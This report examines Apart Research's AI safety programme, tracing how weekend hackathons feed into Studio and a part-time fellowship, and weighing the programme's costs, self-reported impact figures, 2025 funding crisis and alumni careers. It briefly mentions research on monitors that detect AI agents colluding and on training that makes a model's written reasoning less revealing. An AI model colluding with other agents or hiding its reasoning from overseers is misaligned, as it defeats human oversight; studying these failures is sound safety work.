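# Apart Research's hackathon-to-fellowship programme: outcomes and criticisms

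## How does Apart take people from a weekend hackathon to a fellowship?

Apart Research is a nonprofit that started in 2022 and works on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It runs weekend hackathons, which it calls Sprints. Teams at a Sprint do a small piece of research and hand in a short report, instead of building software as they would at an ordinary hackathon. Apart then takes a small share of the teams through Studio, where they turn the report into a research proposal, and the Lab Fellowship, where they turn the proposal into an academic paper. In a November 2025 funding appeal, Apart said its focus was converting "technical talent into published AI safety researchers". Nearly everything known about how the stages run comes from Apart itself, and its documents differ on some details.

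### The sprint

Suppose a software engineer in Nairobi, a physicist who works for a bank in Buenos Aires, and a student in Hanoi join Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026). None of them has worked in AI safety, but the sign-up form includes "no prior experience" as an answer. The event runs online from 6 to 8 November 2026, with an in-person site in Los Angeles, and covers what can go wrong when many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) work together. The three choose the oversight track, one of four, and build a monitor meant to detect agents colluding.

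By the end of Sunday, participants must upload a title, a short summary and a PDF report, and say whether they would like to publish the project. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional. Help over the weekend is fairly light. At a sprint in January 2026, Apart Research offered each team $400 of computing credit and a series of talks. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) lists the sprint of 11 to 13 December as free to join, with $500 of credit on a sponsor's platform for every participant. Cash prizes at the November event total $4,000 across all tracks, with another $4,000 for teams at the Los Angeles site.

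Outside judges then score the reports. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) is a rare account of this step by someone who does not work for Apart. Tim Schipper judged eight of the 234 entries to a September 2026 sprint on AI incidents. Apart asked for a score from one to five on each of three scales: how much the idea would matter if it worked, how soundly the team had carried it out, and how clearly they had written it up. It suggested spending twenty to thirty minutes on each report, including writing a critique that goes to the team without the judge's name. Under Apart's scoring guide, a three means "solid hackathon work", and no more than 5 to 10% of projects should get a five on any one scale.

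Schipper liked the guide but doubted his own consistency, so he wrote a short script to check it. His average score for presentation had risen from 2.50 over the first four reports to 3.25 over the last four. With so few reports, the later ones might simply have been clearer, but when he reread the first four, he decided he had judged two of them too harshly. This is only one unusually careful judge and a few reports, but it is still a reason not to read much into a small difference between two teams' scores.

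### Studio

Apart invites the most promising projects, usually the top 5 to 20%, to Studio, according to the May 2026 version of its fellowships page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. The sprint report serves as the application, so teams don't apply separately. The invitation is provisional. Teams have about two weeks to rework the report into a polished blog post, which Apart's Studio staff review before admitting anyone, according to *Blogpost Studio Application*, Apart's guide for invited teams.

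Apart wants to see a real improvement on the weekend's work, with plainer language, better plots, more samples, some analysis of uncertainty, and a comparison with the most similar earlier research. It advises against changing the method because teams that try are likely to take on more than they can finish. Suppose the student in Hanoi has exams and stops here, which the rules allow. The other two run their monitor on more transcripts, add error bars and are accepted.

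Studio teams spend about the next four weeks developing a formal research proposal, which may double as a grant application. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart Research's handbook for these teams, calls the work "self-driven". Apart provides templates, tutorials and computing credit, offers feedback sessions on request over Discord, and asks each member to fill in a five-minute progress form every week. The stated goal is to test one's "fit as an AI safety researcher", so Apart is assessing the people as well as the idea. It may turn down a proposal and still invite a reliable member to join another team.

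Apart has given different lengths for Studio. It called Studio a four-week accelerator in its 2025 fundraising proposal and gave four to six weeks in its November 2025 appeal, while the times listed on its fellowships page add up to seven or eight weeks. Most of the difference depends on whether the weeks spent on the blog post are counted.

### The Lab Fellowship

Apart's staff pick the proposals that best suit the fellowship, and they also consider whether the team can work well remotely and put in the hours. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, according to Apart's fellowships page. Since 5–20% of sprint projects are invited to Studio, roughly 2–8% reach the fellowship. This estimate is rough because the invitation rate counts projects while the 40% counts people, and some invited teams never hand in a blog post.

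Fellows have twelve to twenty-four weeks to produce a paper and submit it to an academic conference. They can keep their jobs during the fellowship. Apart asks for at least ten hours a week, with more around submission deadlines. It pays no stipend by default, but it covers computing costs, supports conference travel and helps teams apply for outside grants. Fellows are the lead authors of whatever they publish and may list Apart as their affiliation.

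Each team's main contact is a research project manager. Apart Research's advert for the post, *Research Project Manager*, offers a part-time contract of 20 to 30 hours a week. The manager holds the kickoff meeting, reviews proposals and drafts, checks that the team delivers what it promised and finds experts for the team to talk to. This differs from a fellowship in which a senior scientist supervises each participant. Apart describes its expert involvement as "low-touch" and presents that as an advantage, because senior researchers are scarce and a programme that depends on them can grow only as fast as it finds them. Relying less on experts also lets Apart open a programme in a new area before many experts exist.

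The drawback is that the team has to supply much of the scientific judgement itself, and newcomers tend to lack the judgement to tell which questions deserve six months of work. In a funding proposal for the first half of 2024, Apart listed aspiring researchers spending "too much time on fruitless research" among the ways it might fail. Its remedy at the time was regular discussion with mentors, and it budgeted for 200 hours of outside senior mentoring at about $50 an hour.

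### Why the entry is wide and the exit narrow

Apart starts with a weekend because other routes into the field require a bigger commitment. Many research fellowships require people to move city or leave work for months, and someone with a salary and a family may well refuse to do that just to find out whether the work suits them. A sprint takes one weekend, and Apart particularly wants to attract working professionals. It reported on its fellowships page that its current participants had a median of 4.3 years' professional experience and that 74% of them were working professionals.

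A finished report also shows Apart whether a person can pose a question, test it and write up the answer, which a CV does not. In a 2025 reply to comments about its work, Apart Research said that hackathons engage people directly with research "without CV discrimination". This could help a physicist with no publications in machine learning, who would fare badly in a pile of applications but might do very well in a sprint. But forty-eight hours favour people who code quickly and choose small questions, and research over several months also requires other skills. Studio partly addresses this, since its blog post and proposal reward revision and planning, but it is only open to people who have already done well in a hackathon.

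The paper at the end matters because employers can recognise it. Apart calls publications "professional validation" for a move into a research job. Machine learning researchers publish mostly through annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, whereas scientists in other fields would use journals. A main-conference paper has passed the conference's full peer review, in which several reviewers score the paper, the authors answer their criticisms, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. A workshop paper is accepted at a smaller event attached to the conference, often a single day on one topic. Review there is usually lighter, and authors often bring unfinished work to get comments on it. Many workshops let authors submit the same work to a main conference later.

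Workshop papers and conference papers are both real publications, and a workshop is a sensible place for someone's first piece of research. But they are different achievements, and a phrase like "published at NeurIPS" can cover either. Apart counted papers at "top-tier academic ML workshops and conferences" together in its proposal for 2024 and separated the two in its November 2025 appeal, so the date of a claim affects how to read it.

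Few participants reach the fellowship, mostly because of money and staff time. In the same November 2025 appeal, Apart said that a sprint for 300 or more people costs about $12,500, a Studio place about $1,000 and a fellowship place about $5,000. A sprint therefore costs roughly $40 per participant, so one fellow costs as much as about 120 sprint participants. Apart wrote that it had "purposely designed a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit", and that off-boarding people after a sprint or Studio "is a feature". Those who leave still have some research experience and a piece of work to show, while Apart reserves its closer support for the people and projects it thinks are strongest.

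This design makes it harder to know the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to a person or project and what would have happened without Apart. Suppose an engineer completes the fellowship and takes a job in AI safety in June, but would have found a similar job the following June without Apart. The counterfactual effect on her career is one year of safety work, but someone who simply counted alumni in jobs would credit Apart with her whole career.

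A programme that picks the most able and committed people at every step will finish with people who already had better prospects than most. Some of them would have entered the field anyway. One would therefore expect fellows to have good careers whether Apart teaches well or only selects well. Selecting well has some value if employers would otherwise have overlooked these people, but it is a different service from training them.

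### How the programme has changed since 2022

Apart's hackathons came before its fellowship. It announced one called the Black Box Investigation on 12 September 2022, according to the list of posts under *Apart Research* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Apart itself counts its sprints from November of that year. Early on, it also called them Alignment Jams.

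The Lab Fellowship followed in 2023. Promising weekend projects tend to stall once participants return to work, and a commenter on the funding site Manifund urged Apart to help teams carry on. Esben Kran, who then led Apart, replied in a comment of about 2023 under Manifund's *Six-month support for a Program Manager* that the Apart Lab already helped teams finish and publish their projects. At that stage, teams went almost directly from a sprint into a fellowship of three to six months. In its proposal for 2024, Apart named poor selection of fellows as another possible cause of failure and planned to judge candidates partly on "an initial trial phase". It added Studio in late 2024 to make the pipeline more efficient, and Studio looks like a fuller version of that trial.

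Apart's leadership changed in 2025, around the time of a fundraising campaign on which its survival depended. Apart told donors that Kran had become chairman of the board and would stay on as interim chief executive while he helped find a successor. He was by then building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. In October 2026, Apart's staff page, *About*, listed Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, an internal appointment, as chief executive and Kran as a board member.

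The sprint is no longer the only way into a fellowship. Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships of about sixteen weeks, in which an outside organisation sets the research questions and provides mentors. Some recruit through their own sprint, and others take applications directly. One example is the part-time programme on secure software that Apart ran with Atlas Computing. Apart Research's call for applicants, *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, closed on 31 May 2026.

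The Apart Fellowship departs further from the original model in *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 listing by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The listing describes a fellowship of six to eight weeks, full-time and in person, and gives the locations as San Francisco and Berlin. Research managers are still involved, and expert mentors join remotely. People can presumably get further in two months of full-time work than at ten hours a week. But the physicist at the bank could hardly attend, and the case for the original model rested on people like him.

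It is less clear whether Apart still runs Studio as a separate stage. In May 2026, its fellowships page still placed Studio between the sprint and the fellowship. But for the November and December sprints, Apart says under "follow-up program" only that selected teams "continue through the Apart Fellowship", the current name for the Lab Fellowship. Apart may have closed Studio, or may now treat it as the fellowship's first phase.

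Apart has also begun to do more research with its own staff. A new Research Division studies harmful manipulation, or how AI systems could steer people against their interests. According to Apart's job advert *Technical Project Manager*, part of the funding comes from a 36-month contract that Apart and four other organisations won with the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under European law. In late 2026, Apart's website presented this research first and the sprints and fellowships second. By December, Apart had added another programme, Grand Challenges, for work on hard open problems in AI safety.

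## What do Apart's impact reports count, and how have funders judged them?

Apart mostly publishes its results when it is asking for money. The early-2024 figures in the table come from a funding proposal, the latest ones from a November 2025 appeal, and those in between from the campaign page that Apart Research (2025) published when it was about to run out of money. The campaign also promoted Impact Report V1.0, Apart's first overall account of its results, which covers the period from its founding to June 2025.

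| | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 19 | 42 | 45 |
| Sprint participants | 1,248 | 3,500+ | 5,000+ |
| Sprint reports | 209 | not given | 485 |
| Studio participants | no Studio yet | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 3 to 6 | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 2 expected | 26 | 30 |

These are all Apart's own counts, and none of the three documents mentions an outside check. Around the start of 2024, a reviewer on Manifund asked whether Apart was exaggerating in its application. Apart replied that "all numbers presented are correct" and offered to send evidence.

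Apart's totals are not always consistent, though. Apart labelled its November figures as up to date, but the counts of fellows and papers had not changed since mid-2025. In the same appeal, Apart reported that NeurIPS had accepted one of its papers for the main conference and four for workshops since June. Apart may leave workshop papers out of the 22, but that would not explain the missing conference paper. It also reported five sprints since June, while the total rose by only three. The early-2024 proposal lists three accepted papers in one passage and six published papers in another. These discrepancies are small, and the missing papers understate Apart's output. But Apart seems to have copied some numbers from one appeal to the next, so they are best read as approximate.

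### Participants, papers and placements

The number of participants is the largest figure and probably the most loosely counted. In November 2025, Apart gave "1000+ participants" for a sprint that was taking place that same weekend, which suggests it counted registrations. Registrations can far exceed attendance. At the Bogotá site of a 2026 sprint, 179 people applied and 33 attended. If each of the 485 reports had three authors, there were fewer than 1,500 authors in total, some of whom may have entered several sprints. The other 3,500 or so participants may have listened to talks, given up partway or never attended.

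Reports are therefore a better measure of how many people did some research, and by that measure Apart has grown quickly. The sprint that included Bogotá drew 216 reports, and the September 2026 sprint that Schipper helped judge drew 234. Together they drew nearly as many reports as Apart collected in its first three years.

Dividing 22 papers by 485 reports gives about 4.5%. Not every paper began at a sprint, and teams from late 2025 had not had time to publish, so this figure is not the chance that a weekend project becomes a paper. It is also a poor measure of how well Apart supports people, because Apart turns most projects away on purpose.

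Comparing papers with fellows is more useful, and it suggests that most teams that reach the fellowship probably publish something. There were 105 fellows and 22 papers, or nearly five fellows for every paper, but the members of a team share a paper. If each team had three or four fellows, there were 26 to 35 teams, and about 60% to 85% of them published. This is a guess, since Apart does not give the number of teams, and one team may have written two papers. The estimate fits the early record. By the start of 2024, ten of the first 24 fellows had finished their research, with three papers accepted and five under review.

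The 30 placements equal 29% of the 105 fellows, but some of the people Apart placed had only taken part in a sprint. If ten of them had, the share of fellows who found a job would be 19%. Apart has probably missed some people as well. Esben Kran, its founder, wrote in a 2023 comment on Manifund that Apart had lacked the capacity to follow everyone's career and that its data was "not comprehensive". Two years later, Apart said that organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it of several career moves missing from its records. The true rate for fellows could therefore be higher or lower than 29%.

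It is also unclear what Apart counts as a placement, because neither the campaign page nor the November appeal defines the word. In mid-2025, Apart gave donors a longer list of employers that included METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list also included HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, AI for Animals, which works on how AI will affect animals, and a start-up that an alumnus had co-founded. Four of the placements were research leads at one company, Martian. When Kran described where alumni had gone in 2023, he counted jobs at Apart itself.

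Some of these jobs clearly belong in the count, since someone at a commercial security firm may do more to make AI safe than someone at a nonprofit with "safety" in its name. But a donor who reads "30 placements" in an appeal about AI safety will probably picture 30 safety researchers, and helping an animal group think about AI is a different result, however worthwhile. Apart does at least list places on other training programmes separately; counting them as jobs would have inflated the total, because people in this field often do one fellowship after another.

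Apart's list of institutions that have cited its research has a similar problem. Apart compiled the list when it re-ran part of its evaluation after Impact Report V1.0. Its several dozen entries include OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the game company Ubisoft and the institute that operates the Hubble telescope. Meta appears under three names. A single author's affiliation seems to be enough to put an institution on the list, so the list's length mainly shows that researchers in many places have come across Apart's papers.

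### What participants said in surveys

In the early-2024 proposal, Apart reported survey results from sprint participants. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.6 out of 10 and reported a shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. Eighty percent said the weekend had been worth at least two to ten times as much as what they would otherwise have done. Apart did not give the number of respondents or the response rate.

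Apart called the first result a "net promoter score", but it is an average. A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer nine or ten minus the percentage who answer six or below. If 60% of participants answer nine and the rest answer eight, the average is 8.6 and the net promoter score is 60. If 65% answer ten and the rest answer six, the average is still 8.6, but the net promoter score is only 30. Apart's average is good, but it doesn't show how many participants were lukewarm.

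Apart has not always described the career figure in the same way. Its 2023 application on Manifund called it a "9.15% increase in AIS career probability", where AIS stands for AI safety. A rise of 9.15 percentage points would take a 40% chance of entering the field to about 49%, while a rise of 9.15 per cent would take it to just under 44%. Apart probably meant percentage points both times. But the number was the same in both documents even though Apart had run six more sprints in between, so the later figure may not include participants from those sprints.

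The third result depends on what participants would otherwise have been doing. A student who would have spent the weekend watching television can honestly say that a sprint was worth ten times as much. Such answers show that participants felt they had used their time well, which a free weekend event needs to keep attracting people, but donors can't use them to judge how much the sprint achieved.

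All three surveys would be weak evidence about careers even if everyone had responded, because people answer soon after finishing something difficult with a group they have come to like. Those who dropped out partway through are also less likely to answer. It is easy to report being nine points more likely to change career, but doing it may mean a pay cut, months of applications and a difficult conversation at home. To learn whether the shift lasted, Apart would have to ask the same people again a year or two later.

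Even that would leave problems, as MATS shows. MATS is a well-known fellowship that pairs newcomers with senior AI safety researchers and surveys its alumni. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates it among the most transparent programmes in the field. Still, only 46% of alumni responded, and MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" answers about its effect on them into one category. It also had no comparison group. Apart's survey figures provide less evidence than this, so they are weak support for claims about careers.

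The organiser of the Bogotá sprint site was a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon and started preparing six weeks ahead. By the organiser's count, 25 of the 33 people who came on the Friday went on to submit a report, though the last day was a national election day. Most participants had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who filled in a survey beforehand, two had published work in the field, and nine had at most taken a course or done some reading.

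These newcomers did well. Six of Bogotá's eleven reports scored in the top fifth of all 216, compared with about two expected by chance. Two also won prizes, but that is weaker evidence because three of the six winning places were set aside for Latin America. Bogotá was the most successful of 17 sites, so its results should not be taken as typical. Only two of New Delhi's 21 reports reached the top fifth. Bogotá's organiser was also looking for funding to do this work full-time.

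Sixteen people from the site answered Apart's survey after the event, and nine answered a shorter one about the site itself. About half of those who attended therefore responded, and they were probably the more enthusiastic ones. When the organiser wrote the account, Apart had not yet chosen which teams would continue. The organiser thought most of the value of a weekend event came from what happened afterwards, and worried that a part-time volunteer could not keep people engaged.

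### What the programme costs

In November 2025, Apart used averages from recent cohorts to set prices of about $1,000 for a Studio place, $5,000 for a fellowship place and $12,500 for a sprint. It said that adding a person to an existing cohort would cost much less, and that a sprint could take two or three times as many people for little extra money. That is plausible for online events, where the website, talks and publicity cost about the same for 300 people as for 600, but less so for the fellowship, where each new team needs a research manager's time.

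Estimates of a sprint's cost have varied considerably. In its 2023 application, Apart sought $50,000 to run five sprints, or $10,000 each. The campaign page listed three sprints at $50,000, or nearly $17,000 each. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four sprints, or about $32,500 each. The grants may have covered staff or prizes that the other figures leave out. Local sites can add to the cost. The Bogotá site had an unpaid organiser and cost $3,430, or $104 per attendee, of which Apart paid about $3,030.

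The fellowship's stated price also leaves out donated computing and the fellows' time. Apart said that every $5,000 donation would come with more than $5,000 of free computing from its partners, so the resources behind one fellow are worth at least twice that price. Fellows work at least ten hours a week, usually without pay. A donor can reasonably ignore these contributions, but they matter when judging whether the fellowship is a good use of the field's resources.

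Apart also told donors that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. Five fellows at $5,000 each cost the same, and Apart has had about five fellows per paper, so it may have calculated one price from the other.

In 2025, Apart sought a budget of $954,800 for twelve months. Of this, $691,200 would pay eight full-time staff, $156,000 would cover travel and programme expenses, and $107,600 would cover software, office rent and the organisation that handled Apart's accounts.

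Between early 2024 and mid-2025, Apart took on roughly 57 fellows and ran 16 sprints a year, and Studio was on course for about 80 people a year. At Apart's unit prices, a year at that pace would cost about $565,000, or three-fifths of the budget. Staff probably account for much of the difference, since Apart had about four full-time employees when it calculated the November prices, half the number in the campaign budget. Some of the rest would have paid for research and policy work outside the pipeline.

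Apart planned to publish 10 to 15 papers with the full budget, which works out to $64,000 to $95,000 per paper. This overstates the cost of a paper, since the money would also have paid for sprints and training. But $25,000 understates it for a donor deciding whether Apart should exist at all, because a paper also depends on the sprints that found its authors and the staff who kept the organisation running.

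### The 2025 funding crisis

Grant-makers are the closest thing Apart has had to outside assessors, although few have explained their decisions in public. The best public explanation comes from Renan Araujo, who contributed $5,000 to Apart's sprints in 2023 from a budget he distributed through Manifund. That April he had run a sprint for about 30 people through a programme for Brazilian students. Apart supplied good questions, speakers and mentors, which would have been too much work for his team to find. One participant who had drifted away from AI governance came back to it and used the weekend's project to get into a fellowship.

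Araujo was less sure about the research. He wanted someone with a more technical background to assess it, and he wondered whether Apart put too much emphasis on publishing work that "might not be that high quality", though he thought peer review might address this. He limited his grant to a tenth of his budget because he expected to find other projects where the money would make more difference. Two other funders also gave, but neither had written down a first-hand assessment. One mostly deferred to Araujo, and the other cited the good things he had heard about Kran.

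Larger grants followed. ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave Apart $59,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* (2026). Apart's proposal at the time asked for about $248,000 to run and expand its work for six months. In an early version of its campaign page, Apart Research (2025) said it had raised about $680,000 over the previous year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. So several specialist funders had reviewed and funded Apart's work shortly before the crisis.

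That money was due to run out in June 2025. Apart had expected a new grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, but the fund turned it down. Apart said the fund was short of money and refused only because the request was so large. It also said its application was the second highest-rated of those its evaluator at the fund was handling. Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any support, but its grants had been smaller than Apart hoped. Apart felt that Open Philanthropy's reviews lacked depth and gave it no chance to answer doubts before a decision.

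Independent evidence supports the first part of this, that money was tight. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its funding round for early 2025, it told applicants that there were many more promising projects than before and that much less money was available for many of them. It planned to reconsider how good a project had to be to get a grant. The announcement doesn't mention Apart, and the fund's managers may have liked Apart while thinking that the same sum would do more good across several smaller projects. The high rating is Apart's own account of what it heard. Neither funder has published its reasons, and Open Philanthropy's page on its two grants gives only the amount and the purpose.

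Apart also blamed itself for assuming that its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, for treating good results on one grant as a sign that it would get the next, and for spending too little time meeting funders in San Francisco and London. It also said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, while only three large funders paid for the general work of bringing people into the field. If that is right, the crisis reflected a shortage of money for recruitment and training more than a low opinion of Apart's research.

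Apart then asked the public for donations. It said on its campaign page that $238,700 would keep its research and events going for three months and $477,400 would last until the end of the year. With only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and all its programmes. Donations on Manifund started slowly. The first ten donors gave $346 in total, in amounts from $10 to $60, and Apart could receive nothing until the page reached $10,000. Apart was also collecting money through its own website, so the Manifund donations were only part of the campaign.

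Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, was among those who supported Apart. He seems to have raised Kran's move away from running Apart, since most of Apart's reply was about that. A donor had reason to ask, because Kran was building Seldon while still serving as Apart's interim chief executive. Apart answered that the two organisations shared a mission but did separate work, and that it was already reorganising by running sprints more often and making changes based on its impact evaluations.

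Apart survived on a smaller scale and kept running sprints through the autumn. In the November appeal, it said that it was "operating at capacity" and could not support all the qualified people who applied. It did not say in the appeal how much the summer campaign had raised. It now asked for smaller sums, with $90,000 for another research manager and $80,000 for someone to handle communications.

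The Long-Term Future Fund, which refused Apart, is now closing. In a 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers explained that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Lack of money was not among the reasons. Other grant-makers had set up large programmes in AI safety, and new funders were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. With that much money available, Apart would find it harder to attribute a refusal today to a funder's shortage of funds.

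## Where did the alumni go, and how much was due to Apart?

While raising money in 2025, Apart Research admitted that it had underrated how much anecdotes matter in grant applications. In its November appeal, it named six alumni who had found jobs or founded organisations, and linked to a longer list of its "best case studies". These selected stories show what can happen to a participant, but they are a poor guide to the usual result. It also matters whether a sprint or the fellowship led to someone's job, because a sprint lasts a weekend and costs Apart about $40 per participant, while the fellowship involves months of support at about $5,000 a place.

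### Jobs

Sami Jawhar's case has the most outside evidence. Apart Research said in November 2025 that he had joined METR's technical staff largely because of a sprint project. A few months earlier, its campaign page had described an unnamed serial entrepreneur, almost certainly Jawhar, who had a background in physics and robotics and went to work at METR after taking part in a March 2024 sprint that Apart ran with METR. On its home page, *From Idea to Impact*, Apart said that more than 100 participants in what was probably the same sprint produced 230 ideas for testing AI models and built 28 of them. METR develops such tests, so the weekend also served as a work trial.

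Other records confirm that he got the job. His contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI, *Sami JAWHAR* (2025), lists him as METR technical staff in April 2025. His profile on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, *Sami Jawhar*, lists him as an author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), one of METR's best-known papers, which rates AI agents by how long their tasks would take a person. METR did not list Jawhar among its technical staff in November 2026, so he may have left or moved to another role there. Apart's count of placements would not show a departure, because it records people taking jobs and not how long they stay.

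Jawhar also worked on a Lab project after the sprint, but Apart credits the sprint with his job at METR. Someone with his record might have been hired there by applying in the usual way, though it is harder to guess whether he would have thought of applying.

Luke Marks is the clearest case for the fellowship. Apart quoted his estimate that it gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress" on the way to becoming a research fellow at Anthropic. That title may refer to Anthropic's fellows programme rather than a staff job. Anthropic has described its fellows as working full-time with its researchers for six months without being employees, and it tells applicants that it does not guarantee them a job afterwards.

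Marks has kept publishing. His ML Anthology author page (*Marks, Luke*) lists two main-conference papers: a NeurIPS 2024 paper on what language models learn from human feedback, and an ICLR 2026 paper on how training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. His co-authors on the NeurIPS paper included Fazl Barez, who had been Apart's research director, and Clement Neo, an Apart research assistant. None of the 2024 co-authors worked on the ICLR paper, so Marks can evidently do good research without the people who first helped him.

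Philip Quirke is the sort of person Apart most wants to reach. By his own account, he went from IT professional with no AI experience to research lead in under two years. Apart says he led research at Martian, took a post at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, wrote five papers and won $90,000 in grants. It does not say which stages of the programme he completed, though the number of papers suggests he did the fellowship.

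These cases are partly connected. The author page *Luke Marks*, in an online library of language-processing papers, lists a 2025 paper that Marks, Quirke and Neo wrote with others on how models turn questions into database queries. Apart's four placements at Martian were all on one new interpretability team, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, so one employer's decision to build that team may account for all four. Alumni continuing to work together is a benefit of the programme, but four placements on one team are weaker evidence than four unrelated employers each choosing an Apart alumnus.

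Apart said that Prithvi Shahani used his portfolio to get a position at Anthropic, but gave no job title, date or stage. His role matters because Anthropic employs people to make AI more capable as well as to make it safer. In its proposal for early 2024, Apart listed unintentionally helping organisations that focus on capabilities as one way it might fail.

Apart Research's earliest placements were mostly at Oxford. In an application for 2024 funding, it said that two fellows had secured research positions there and that a third had become a contractor at METR. Its staff had close ties to an Oxford research group at the time, which may have helped. Outsiders struggle to get introductions to senior researchers on their own, so one could make a large difference to someone's career. But such introductions depend on who works at Apart, and Barez, for one, has since left.

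### New organisations and later research

Two of the six alumni in the November appeal founded organisations. Cameron Tice started Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of models' written reasoning, and said that his life changed when he applied for an Apart sprint. Zainab Ali Majid worked in digital forensics before her fellowship and went on to found Asymmetric Security. She said that all of her work in AI security "traces back to my involvement with Apart". (Seldon, the company that Esben Kran built, is a venture by Apart's own founder and is not evidence of what the programme does for participants.)

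Founding an organisation could be a bigger result than taking a job. METR would probably have given Jawhar's place to someone else, so the gain from his being there is only the difference between the two, whereas Geodesic might not exist without Tice. But founding an organisation is only a start, and Apart's appeal did not tell donors what either one had published, raised or built. Apart's 2025 list of placements included the co-founder of an unnamed start-up valued at $20 million. This may be Majid, whom Apart's home page once described as the founder of a company in "stealth", meaning it had not yet been publicly announced. The valuation reflects what investors expect the company to be worth, not whether it has made any AI system safer.

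Sprints have also led people into research without a placement through Apart. One participant first tried interpretability at a sprint, now works on it full-time and has published at the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML. Chandler Smith, a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, credits Apart's "initial spark" for his move out of engineering. A weekend can plausibly show people that they enjoy a kind of work, but they must learn to do it elsewhere, and an interested engineer might have found the subject through a course or a friend a few months later.

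Thirteen supporters commented under an early version of Apart Research's campaign page about what Apart had done for them or for the field, and none named a job they had got through it. They mostly described first steps. Lucie Philippon said her sprint reports were her first publications, and Jeremias Ferrao said the sprints and the Lab had led to his first workshop paper. Felix Michalak wrote that almost nobody else offered people at his stage a way into the field. If he is right, Apart makes the most difference at the start of a career, when its effect is hardest to measure.

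### Further training

Many alumni joined other programmes rather than going straight into work. Apart has listed MATS, ERA, ARENA, LASR, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal and Constellation among the destinations. Most of these offer supervised research, while ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for it.

Credit is hard to divide when someone has been through several programmes. Suppose an engineer does a sprint, then ARENA, then MATS, and then joins an AI safety team. All three programmes can truthfully count her among their successes. If she needed all three, each made the whole difference, because she would not have the job if she had missed one. If any one would have been enough, no single programme made a difference, because she would still have had the other two. Giving each programme a third of the credit would be wrong in both cases.

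An independent researcher measured how common these sequences are, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 52 Apart fellows. The table compares Apart with three of the other fellowships and with the whole sample.

| | People | Did another fellowship afterwards | Did one before | Did one before, after or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) | 11 (21.2%) |
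| MATS | 218 | 15 (6.9%) | 33 (15.1%) | 45 (20.6%) |
| ERA | 84 | 17 (20.2%) | 8 (9.5%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 10 (14.9%) | 8 (11.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 72 (11.1%) | 80 (12.4%) | 139 (21.5%) |

Apart's fellows were more likely than average to do another fellowship afterwards, as you'd expect from a part-time programme for beginners. But the difference is small. Nine of the 52 did another one, compared with about six at the average rate. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Eleven fellows did another fellowship either before or after Apart. Six did one before and nine did one after, so four must have done both.

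The profiles also cover only about half of the 105 fellows Apart has counted. People write their own profiles, and those who stayed in AI safety have more reason to mention the fellowship than someone who went back to a bank after a few months of evening research. The sample therefore probably overstates how committed alumni are to AI safety, both for Apart and for the other eight programmes.

The researcher also estimated that about 80% of the whole sample still worked in AI safety, and that around 30 people (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. These estimates came from a quick analysis that used AI tools to extract the data and informal judgement to decide what counted as AI safety, and the researcher advised treating them as a rough guide. There is no separate figure for Apart, whose fellows made up 8% of the sample. Even if only 40% of Apart's fellows had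 stayed in the field, compared with 80% of everyone else, the overall figure would have been 77%.

MATS got a similar result in its 2024 alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. More than a third of these were doing independent research, which may mean living on a grant or savings. Fewer than half of alumni responded, and if none of the others worked on alignment, the share would fall to about 36%. The gap between the 78% and Apart's 30 placements among 105 fellows does not show that MATS is better at getting people into the field, because the two figures count different things.

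### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Around the start of 2024, a reviewer on Manifund asked Apart how a funder could know that a participant who later got a post at Oxford would not have found something equally impressive without Apart. Apart argued that a peer-reviewed paper, especially as first author, is nearly necessary for most research careers, and that its fellows would be less likely to produce one alone.

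To show that papers matter, Apart reported that fellows had spent most of their time in job interviews discussing their Lab projects, and that one interviewer had called the programme a strong part of a fellow's CV. Employers clearly take an interest in this work, but a candidate who had spent those months on a different project would presumably have discussed that instead. Jawhar's case also counts against the idea that a paper is nearly essential, since Apart itself credits his job to a weekend hackathon.

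Apart admitted that evidence of fellows needing its help was "harder to come by". It could offer only the fellows' own belief that they would not have achieved as much alone. That belief is reasonable for someone like Quirke, who had no experience in AI, but less so for a graduate student with a supervisor.

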